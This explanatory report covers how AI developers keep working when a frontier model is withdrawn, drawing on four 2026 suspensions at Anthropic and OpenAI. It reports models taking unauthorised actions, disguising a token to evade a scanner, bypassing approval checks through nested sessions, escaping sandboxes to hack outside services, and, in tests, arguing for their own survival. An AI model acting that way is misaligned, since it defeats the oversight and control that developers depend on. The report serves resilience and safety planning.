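# How an AI developer can keep operating when its frontier model is withdrawn

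## What does withdrawing a frontier model from its own developer involve?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, or frontier models, also use them for much of their own work. Withdrawal means such a company ends or suspends its use of a model it has trained, entirely or only for some users, tools or workloads. A government may order this, the company may come to distrust the model, or the model may stop working. In each case the company still has code to ship, experiments to finish and computing clusters to keep running.

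A developer that withdraws its frontier model from its own staff loses the work the model does each day. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, engineers describe code changes and Claude writes them. An automated reviewer, also Claude, checks each change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge into the company's codebase. Researchers give agents a question, and the agents write the experiment, run it and report the result, while other sessions investigate training runs that keep crashing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally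 take two to three days.

An agent here is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code, change files or operate systems over many steps. The harness is the software that gives the model those tools, along with memory, permissions and instructions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. A broader definition, covering any use of a model inside the company that developed it, suits this report better because Anthropic also sells the models it uses internally. The paper also notes that developers apply their models to high-value work, above all automating AI research, and a withdrawal interrupts that work.

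To withdraw a model, the company closes the route its internal tools use to call it, ends the sessions in progress and revokes their credentials. Some of those sessions will have been halfway through a change. The company then needs a fallback mode, which is a planned way of operating with reduced capability until the model returns or a replacement arrives. There are four to consider. The company can move agent work to a fallback model, usually an older and weaker one. Its staff can follow runbooks, which are written steps for a person to carry out an operation or respond to a fault. It can freeze its infrastructure, banning changes for a time with listed exceptions, or switch systems to read-only mode, so that people and agents can consult them but not change them. Finally, it can keep a human-operable path for its critical systems, which is a tested way for people to run them without a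 language model, though fixed scripts and control software may still be used.

### How far a developer depends on its model

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and are self-reported. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, credited Claude with more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The company also priced its internal use of Claude at the rates it charges customers. The monthly total overtook its spending on personnel, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026, and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Customer prices are not what Anthropic pays to run the model, so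 the comparison is better evidence of heavy use than of what that use is worth.

Code is only part of the work. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) describes an index that rates Anthropic's research and development tasks from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal work records such as Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). For a withdrawal, the AL4 share probably matters more than the share at AL3 or above, because the person supervising an AL4 task has not worked out the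 method and may be slow to take it over.

In the same month, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, which makes between five and six agents per employee. However, agents are not equivalent to staff. Anthropic's study of its own workforce, summarised in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that by August an employee's agents were working six times as many hours as the employee, but also that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

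The 90% figure does not mean that Anthropic without Claude would produce a tenth of what it produces now, partly because it is unclear what the percentages count. The 80% figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders had earlier claimed 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim in late 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that, for the September figure, Anthropic does not define a "contribution", and that the company concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change in what was measured.

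The volume of code merged is a weak measure of its value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had with no AI model, which is close to the comparison that matters for a total withdrawal. Anthropic expects the true multiple to be somewhat lower. Such polls also call for caution. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of model use and concluded that it gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. The listing filing puts code volume per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.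 A jump from eight to 45 within one quarter suggests that the two figures measure different things. The later one is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up.

The more basic reason is that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the other parts allow, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a model makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and that agents do it ten times faster. The engineer's output then rises by a factor of about 1.8, and losing the agents cuts it by about 45%, even if they were writing nearly all the code.

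Anthropic reports this effect in its own operations, where human code review has become a bottleneck. It estimates that in some teams, reading everything that interactive Claude sessions produce could fill more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But it cautions that its computing capacity had also grown, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to limit progress.

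The share of code can also understate dependence. Finding the flag that was crashing those training jobs produced hardly any code, but a company would miss that kind of work within hours. The calculation above also assumes that engineers can go back to writing code at their old pace, which is uncertain.

### Why the cause matters

A developer has to plan for three causes of withdrawal: a legal order, suspected misbehaviour by the model, and a technical failure such as a broken serving system or a faulty update. The cause determines how much notice the company gets, which other models it can still use, and whether it can rely on the withdrawn model's past work.

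A developer is most likely to get some warning when a legal order forces the withdrawal. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a US Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar that would have let the federal government go to court to block models, though by July 2026 objections from Anthropic and Senator Cantwell had stalled it. Court proceedings usually leave time to prepare, even if a judge can act quickly in an emergency. MINT Research also describes a proposal for developers to coordinate pauses through a consortium under the Defense Production Act, and a company that had agreed to such a pause would presumably know the date. If the model misbehaves, there is no time to prepare, because each further hour of use may add to the damage. The company then has every reason to stop the model first and investigate afterwards. Most technical failures are just as sudden.

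Which models the developer can still use depends on the scope of whatever caused the withdrawal. If an order names only one model, the developer can keep using that model's predecessors. If it covers every model above a certain amount of training compute, the developer could lose its fallback model on the same day as its best one. In a debate that MINT Research summarises, Brad Carson defends such compute thresholds as adaptable proxies for regulators.

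When a model is withdrawn for misbehaviour, the company must find out whether the fault is limited to that model or comes from the way it trains all its recent models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fault that appeared with one new internal model, to which the company paused access. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment that keeps an agent away from outside systems), but the new one often kept looking for a way out. If the fault is limited to a new model, an older one may qualify as a trusted model, meaning one that the company judges, on stated evidence, unlikely to cause serious harm in the role it is given. If the problem is instead a technical failure in a serving system, a weaker model that shares that system cannot act as a fallback.

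The withdrawn model's past work is a serious problem mainly when the model was withdrawn for misbehaviour. A legal order gives no reason to doubt code that the model wrote last month, unless the order rests on a finding about the model's conduct. A technical fault may have spoiled some output before anyone noticed, but engineers can often date the fault and recheck later work. Suspected misbehaviour has no such obvious starting point. When a scanner blocked the OpenAI model for using an authentication token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it at runtime. Each step in a sequence like that can look acceptable on its own, so finding nothing wrong with any single action does not clear the model. Anthropic runs every action of the agents on its main platform through an online monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, but that figure does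 not show how much the monitor missed.

If the withdrawn model reviewed code as well as writing it, its reviews come into question too. Newer models may also be in doubt. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. Auditing the code, the reviews and any newer models takes time, which is one argument for freezing infrastructure during the audit.

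In the first hours, a company may not know which cause it is dealing with. In one incident that OpenAI lists, a model whose shell commands had all hung issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. Only a timeout prevented this. OpenAI judged the incident low severity, but an engineer watching it live would have struggled to tell a clumsy repair from something worse. The cautious course is to treat an unexplained failure as misbehaviour until there is evidence of another cause, even though this will cause some unnecessary stoppages.

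### Withdrawing part of a model's use

Developers have a strong motive to withdraw no more than they must. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets using each Claude to help build the next as the company's core business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A complete withdrawal would interrupt that plan as well as daily work, but narrower withdrawals are possible.

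The simplest way to withdraw a model is to stop it and keep the others running. A company can also withdraw it from only some users. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered internal access based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance. A developer that already has such tiers can quickly restrict access, for instance to the people investigating the fault.

A developer can leave the model running but remove the tools it uses to act. The agents in OpenAI's account could post to Slack, open a change request on a public GitHub repository and log in to computing machines. Without write permissions and logins, the model could still explain unfamiliar code or read through error logs. Removing this access is a reasonable response to a model that oversteps its permissions. It protects much less against a model that gives subtly bad advice, since staff may carry out the advice themselves.

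The company can also withdraw the model from only some kinds of work. For example, it can bar the model from training code and security systems but still use it to process contracts and invoices, as Anthropic's staff do with Claude. Pausing training is a different measure, although a company may do both at once. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, recounts that OpenAI paused some training after its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. That pause did not in itself stop staff from using models that were already trained.

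All these narrower cuts require the company to know which agents run on which model, for whom and with what permissions. This is hard to track when agents can start other agents. In another of OpenAI's low-severity incidents, the model opened a nested session of the coding agent Codex to get access to a command-line tool, using an unnecessary setting that skips approval checks. A restriction that applied only to sessions opened by people would not have covered that nested session.

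## What happened when developers suspended their own models in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some use of their own frontier models at least four times in 2026. The US government forced Anthropic's suspension in June. OpenAI made the other three voluntarily, each time because models had acted outside the limits it had set. All four suspensions were partial, because both companies still had other models to use. They are still the closest public evidence of what a developer does when it loses its best model, although both companies wrote mainly about security and customers and said little about how their staff worked without the suspended models.

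### Anthropic and the June export directive

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling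 the model. Since it did not distrust the two models, it had no new reason to audit the code they had written.

This legal order came with little or no warning. The government issued it by letter rather than through a court, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. A developer may therefore not have the weeks to prepare that it expects court proceedings to provide.

The shutdown went further than the order required. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

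Foreign employees lost both models under the terms of the order, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's US staff kept them. Anthropic wrote in one place that it had to disable the models for "all our customers" and in another that it was removing access for "all users", and neither phrase clearly covers employees. Nationality is easier to check for employees than for customers, because an employer normally holds records of their citizenship or work authorisation. Anthropic could therefore have kept the models running for US staff, at least in tools that one person uses alone.

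Access to shared agents is harder to divide by nationality. In *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in general that export controls of this kind can reach internal tools and autonomous agents that send prompts or code to a controlled model, including where foreign employees use the model only indirectly. On that reading, if an automated code reviewer ran on Mythos 5, a foreign engineer's change might have to bypass it, even if a US colleague had set the reviewer up. The company would have to sort its agents by the nationality of everyone whose work passes through them, or remove the model from shared tools. Removing the model is quicker, and it may be the only option available after a letter arrives on a Friday evening.

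Employees who lost access could in principle switch to an older Claude model if their tools allowed it. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether they switched, which model they used or how much it slowed them down.

The government let access return in steps. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials first allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. A few days later, on 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the interval as a period of joint work with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with US interests. Some outside firms seem to have regained access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic's own foreign employees did, which suggests that a government setting the terms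 of return may not put the developer's operational needs first.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May it had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using the model under monitoring when it began taking actions they had not authorised. OpenAI had no warning because its existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, but it was able to choose when to pause access.

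The pause covered only the new model. Earlier models had not shown the same fault, so they were natural fallbacks, but OpenAI did not say whether staff moved their work to one. The trial was small, so probably few people had come to depend on the new model. A developer that found the same fault after a year of general internal use would have far more work to move.

Before restoring access, OpenAI changed both the model and the software around it. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, whereas earlier controls had judged each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to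 inspect.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by reconstructing a small set of the internal settings in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

This is a sensible way to decide whether a model can return, because it uses real work from inside the company. But OpenAI acknowledged that its reconstructions were imperfect and that a model does not repeat the same action on every run, so a replay without problems may partly reflect chance. The settings also came from failures the company already knew about, and its engineers had built the safeguards to address those failures. A good result is therefore weaker evidence about faults that nobody has seen yet.

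OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, and it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards after access resumed. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. Because of such interruptions, staff may get less from a restored model for a while than they did before, so a plan that assumes the disruption ends on the day of restoration will be too optimistic.

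OpenAI did not say when the pause began or ended, how many people it affected, or how much work had to wait until the model returned.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also shut down part of its research infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the incident behind the shutdown, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and four other services that OpenAI did not name.

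On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which gave each job its own enclosed environment for running code. It also paused frontier-model inference (running a model to get its output) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause did not cover runs without such tools, so the models themselves remained available.

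OpenAI's return to work is the most detailed public example of a staged restart. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a narrower and more secure path for executing code "fairly quickly". Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Among other things, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and redesigned its network so that a break-in at one service would not by itself give access to the internet.

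Reviewing workloads individually lets safe work resume without waiting for the hardest case, but it takes up the time of the engineers who understand the systems when they are busiest with repairs. A company could shorten this stage by deciding in advance which workloads matter most and what each one needs to run safely. OpenAI did set one such priority, to move safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

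OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune reports that other research and the company's products for customers did too.

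While OpenAI was still dealing with the first problem, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. A model at that level could plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which took a notable amount of computing power, and told staff to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert they could not quickly clear. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure environments.

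OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the only published figures on how a developer's work shifts when it restricts a model. They come from this second round of restrictions and cover the reinforcement learning workloads the company analysed. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. These three figures imply that Astra-class work accounted for roughly a quarter of the total allocation before the new restrictions, and that the total fell by about 2%.

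So the processors kept running, and OpenAI reports anecdotally that its researchers found other uses for the capacity. It is much less certain that the company's research suffered as little as its computing use did. Researchers may learn less about the next model from an hour of computing spent on an older one, and some of the experiments they ran instead may have been lower priorities. Most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went into testing security improvements, so the figures do not compare the restricted week with a normal one. They also leave out the earlier, sharper drop when the container service went down, which OpenAI showed in a chart but did not give as a percentage in its text.

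These figures also do not cover the agents that staff use for their daily work. The evidence suggests that most of those agents kept running. By the middle of August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. This would be hard to explain if the company had switched off its coding agents. But OpenAI did not say which models those agents ran on, and a record month could still include a week of reduced activity.

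OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It also did not say how many workloads it had stopped or how long a typical one was delayed.

### OpenAI's September pause

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the July and August repairs were insufficient. On 20 September, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot over the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had designed to be offline. As in the July incident, OpenAI had no warning.

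*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, an article on India.com, quotes the company's incident report. OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. Later it also halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, a category it "defined broadly". It would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break into its own systems). It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

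As described, this is the widest of the four suspensions, because it was not confined to research clusters or to a single model. Its effect on staff depends on how broadly OpenAI defined tool use. If the definition included the coding agents that employees use, which cannot work without tools, employees lost their best agents and could at most question the same models in a plain chat. If it covered only research systems, they may have noticed little. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as having resumed "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. This wording fits the broader definition better but does not prove it. Under either definition, the pause did not cover less capable models, which would have been the obvious fallback.

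OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. Counting back from 1 October puts its start on 20 September, the day of the incident. But the company also said it stopped only one training run at first and extended the pause to other work later, so most of the affected work was probably idle for less than 11 days.

To meet its second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI had cut most of the connections through which its models might reach the internet but had kept some for collecting metrics, logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. Any company that restricts a model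 will want to keep such services running, because its engineers need logs and logins to manage the restriction. These services therefore need the same scrutiny as the systems the company has turned off.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, states that the company used its strongest models for the red-teaming. If these included the models it had paused, the pause had an exception for the work needed to end it. If not, OpenAI tested its defences with models weaker than the paused ones, which would be poorer evidence that the defences could hold the paused ones. Similarly, in July and August, security tests took up most of the computing power allocated to Astra-class models. A developer that plans to switch off a model completely should therefore decide beforehand which people or models will test the repairs.

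OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, but without live internet access. It now gives them a stored collection of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not specify what improvements would justify restoring the connection.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, more than three weeks after it had happened. OpenAI based its decision to resume on its own tests. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. How OpenAI's staff worked during the pause remains unclear.

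### The four suspensions compared

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, long-running model | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Government directive over a reported jailbreak | Unauthorised actions in an internal trial | Attack on Hugging Face; later, Astra's cyber capability | Model in training reached the internet |
| **Notice** | Little or none | None, but OpenAI chose when to stop | None for the attack; OpenAI set the timing of the Astra limits | None |
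| **What stopped** | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers and for foreign staff | Internal access to one model | Tool-using frontier inference in research clusters; some training; many Astra workloads | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models |
| **What kept running** | All other Anthropic models | Probably earlier models | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Probably less capable models |
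| **How access returned** | Mythos 5 for selected US firms, then both models | To limited users, with a new monitor | A narrow path for running code, then one workload at a time | After repairs and red-teaming, without live internet in training |
| **Time to return** | 19 days for Fable 5 | Not disclosed | Two weeks for one kind of training; over four weeks for some workloads | Up to 11 days |
| **Not disclosed** | Whether US staff kept access; how staff worked | Dates, number of users, substitute model | Number of workloads stopped; cost in money or output | Effect on staff |

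In all four cases, access returned in stages or with new limits. A fallback therefore has to work alongside a partly restored model as well as replace a fully withdrawn one. For some weeks, a company may have one team using the frontier model, another using its predecessor and a third waiting for approval. OpenAI has since made stages a routine part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate stages for research, internal deployment and external release, with a safety review before a model advances to the next. If OpenAI keeps to this, it could return a withdrawn model to an earlier stage without inventing new rules during an incident.

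The suspensions give a rough idea of how long a fallback must last. Those with public dates lasted from about a week and a half to just over four weeks, and some of the work was still on hold at the end of that time. Staff can postpone most work for a day, and a company can leave its infrastructure unchanged over a weekend, but neither is workable for three weeks. Four cases at two companies are too few to set an upper limit, and neither company lost all its capable models at once.

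Neither company quantified the lost output in its accounts of these suspensions. OpenAI's data on computing power come closest, but they measure research inputs, not output. To estimate the loss, a company could compare the same teams' completed work before, during and after a suspension, and count how many of the postponed tasks they later finished. Both companies already track their staff's use of agents closely enough to attempt this. Without such a comparison, outsiders can estimate the value of a fallback model only indirectly, from how well older models perform on the kinds of tasks staff would give them.

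## How is agent work moved to a weaker model?

An engineer may be able to switch an agent to a fallback model in minutes, just by changing the model's name in a configuration file. It takes longer to deal with tasks the withdrawn model left half finished, adapt software built around its features, and add the checks a weaker model needs. Developers have published very little about making this switch for their own staff, but Anthropic runs an automatic fallback for its customers, and its documentation shows where such a switch can fail.

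### The automatic fallback from Fable to Opus

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

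The switch from Fable to Opus can come in the middle of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, what Opus receives depends on how a developer's software gets answers through the API, the interface for sending requests to the models. If the software receives Fable's answer piece by piece, Opus gets the text written so far and continues from it, but doesn't get Fable's tool calls or its reasoning, the working a model produces before and between its answers. If the software waits for complete answers, Opus starts again without seeing the partial one. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on Opus after the switch until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that a file or search result can trigger the switch, even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

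*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects independent evaluators' measurements of the fallback's effect. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable at 75.14% overall with the fallback on and 74.92% when it counted every refusal as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. The fallback made little difference overall because Fable answered most questions itself. In a full withdrawal, all work would depend on the fallback model, as the refused science questions did.

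The test closest to a developer's own work is Agents' Last Exam, which sets agents long tasks with checkable results. Fable sometimes handed over to Opus mid-task. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6% on those where Opus produced some or all of the response, and 15.8% when Opus 4.8 took the test alone. This suggests that changing models partway through a task need not ruin it. But the classifiers diverted science tasks in particular, so the difference in pass rates may come from the tasks rather than the handover. The share of tasks diverted is also unclear. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, but Fable's combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted.

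This fallback is an incomplete guide to handling a withdrawal, because Opus had to absorb only a small share of Fable's traffic and the API switches models only when a classifier refuses a request. If the first model is overloaded or failing, the API returns an error instead of trying the second. When Fable was withdrawn under the June directive, Claude Marketplaces, a digest for Claude users, reported that new sessions opened on Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, but API calls to Fable returned errors. Software that called Fable through the API therefore stopped working unless its owners had planned for errors as well as refusals.

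### Switching step by step

The order below suits a withdrawal for legal or technical reasons. If a company suspects the model of misbehaviour, it should revoke the model's credentials first, even though it will lose some unfinished work.

The company begins by stopping new tasks. Telling staff to stop is not enough, because agents start other agents, schedulers launch jobs overnight, and retry code resends failed requests. Anthropic warns customers that a fallback setting does not carry over to calls that subagents make from inside a tool, and that retry handlers and background workers each need their own. If engineers add a stop to one application at a time, they will miss some of these calls. It is safer to block the model at a point that all requests pass through. LLM Gateway, a service that routes requests to models from many companies, did this when it suspended Fable 5. It returned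 a clear error to requests that named the model and stopped routing other requests to it, even as a fallback. In June, Anthropic's public notice of the suspension appeared about three and a half hours after the government's letter, judging by the incident log at IsDown, a site that tracks outages.

Staff then decide which unfinished tasks to save. The files an agent has changed survive the switch, but its reasoning may not. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe this for Fable 5.2, released in November. A conversation that moves from Fable 5.2 to another model loses Fable's reasoning, although some platforms keep the earlier model's reasoning when a conversation moves onto Fable. The request still succeeds, so no error alerts the engineers that the fallback model has a record of what Fable did but not why. Agents can limit this loss by writing their plans, decisions and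 remaining steps in a file as they work. If the company distrusts the withdrawn model, however, it cannot rely on those notes either.

Taking over another model's work also seems to carry a penalty of its own. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared conversations that changed models with those that did not. Even a change on the last turn could measurably alter performance, and the models' separate benchmark scores did not predict by how much. Those tests covered question answering and following instructions, not engineering. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested coding agents and found that pass rates depended on when the switch happened, ranging from 66.4% to 73.1% in one family of models and from 63.9% to 72.3% in another. In both families, the timing with the highest pass rate was also the cheapest. These switches were escalations, which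 normally means moves to a stronger model, so a move to a weaker one may carry a larger penalty. A reasonable rule is to restart short tasks from the last good version of the files, and to hand over only long tasks whose finished steps someone can test.

Next, the company revokes the withdrawn model's credentials. If all its agents share one account, this also locks out the fallback model and perhaps conventional automation. Giving each model a separate identity in advance avoids this problem. Jobs that the withdrawn model has already started may continue under their own credentials, and a record of what each agent launched helps the company find them. If the model is under suspicion, there is some reason to revoke its access before asking it for handover notes. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4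 faced replacement. The model tended to argue for its survival by ethical means, but misbehaved when it had no ethical options. This is weak evidence about real operations, but revoking access first takes little effort.

Engineers can now route requests to the fallback model, but it may not have enough capacity. Anthropic's API skips the fallback if that model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit (a cap on requests over a given time). Moving a conversation also takes extra processing because a model's cache of the text it has already processed works only for that model, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. If thousands of long agent sessions move within an hour, the fallback model must process all of them from the beginning, just when capacity is shortest. Moving them in batches spreads the load.

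The harness usually needs changes as well. One setting that controls when a model reasons works only on Sonnet 5.5, and requests that include it fail on most other models, so engineers must remove or change it. On most platforms, recent models don't support an older version of the tool for operating a computer's screen, so a harness that serves two generations may need both versions. Haiku 5.5 divides the same text into more tokens, the fragments that models read, so a conversation that fits one model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) may be too long for another's.

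Some of these changes cause trouble when a conversation returns to the original model. For example, engineers might rewrite an agent's standing instructions for the fallback model and then switch back to Fable 5.2, which rejects a request containing its own earlier reasoning if the text before that reasoning has changed. It is often simpler to start a new conversation with a written summary of the old one. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, staff gave users similar advice after the format of Fable's reasoning made conversations unrecoverable.

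A company can reduce this work by keeping routing, permissions and logs in its own software and converting every model's output to a common format. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends this design for armed forces that depend on commercial models, but does not test it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes an automated tool that updates settings across a codebase and lists what a person should check. The tool runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it helps only while some Claude model is available.

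The fallback model should also get smaller tasks. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex, so instructions that suited Fable may be too demanding for Opus. Engineers can split the work into pieces and test after each one, although pieces that pass separately may still fail together. The agents should get fewer permissions too. For example, an agent could propose a change to a live system but leave a person to apply it, which would add some delay.

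Human reviewers then have to cover more work without any increase in their number. If the automated reviewer also moves to the fallback model, one model may both write and approve changes. People should first read the riskiest changes, such as changes to security systems and shared infrastructure, and any task that switched models partway through. They can find the switched tasks only if the harness records which model took each action. Claude Code logged each switch to Opus separately from the answer, and evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models' work apart.

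Finally, the company reopens workloads in order of priority. The work that keeps other systems running should come first, together with the investigation of the withdrawn model. Software should enforce this order, because automated jobs can otherwise use up the fallback model's capacity before engineers with urgent requests get any. Staff should also watch for refusals, which ordinary error monitoring misses because the API returns them as successful responses. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge.

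### Choosing the fallback model

The most capable replacement is often the withdrawn model's immediate predecessor, but that model is also the most likely to have the same faults. A company therefore has to weigh a replacement's capability against the risk of shared faults, which matters most when the original model was withdrawn for misbehaviour.

Capability should be measured on the task at hand. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, argues that general rankings mislead because a model that leads in coding may handle long customer conversations poorly. He groups 452 public benchmarks under 41 kinds of work so that a bank can compare models on each. A developer could group its internal tasks in the same way and choose one fallback for code review and another for running experiments. It should also test each fallback on work the frontier model has left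 unfinished, since separate scores do not predict how well one model continues another's work.

A company can learn things from its records of internal use that it can't learn from benchmarks, such as how often a model damaged files or ignored an instruction in the company's own systems. But those records apply only to the tasks and permissions the model had at the time, so an older model that has spent a year answering questions has little record as an agent.

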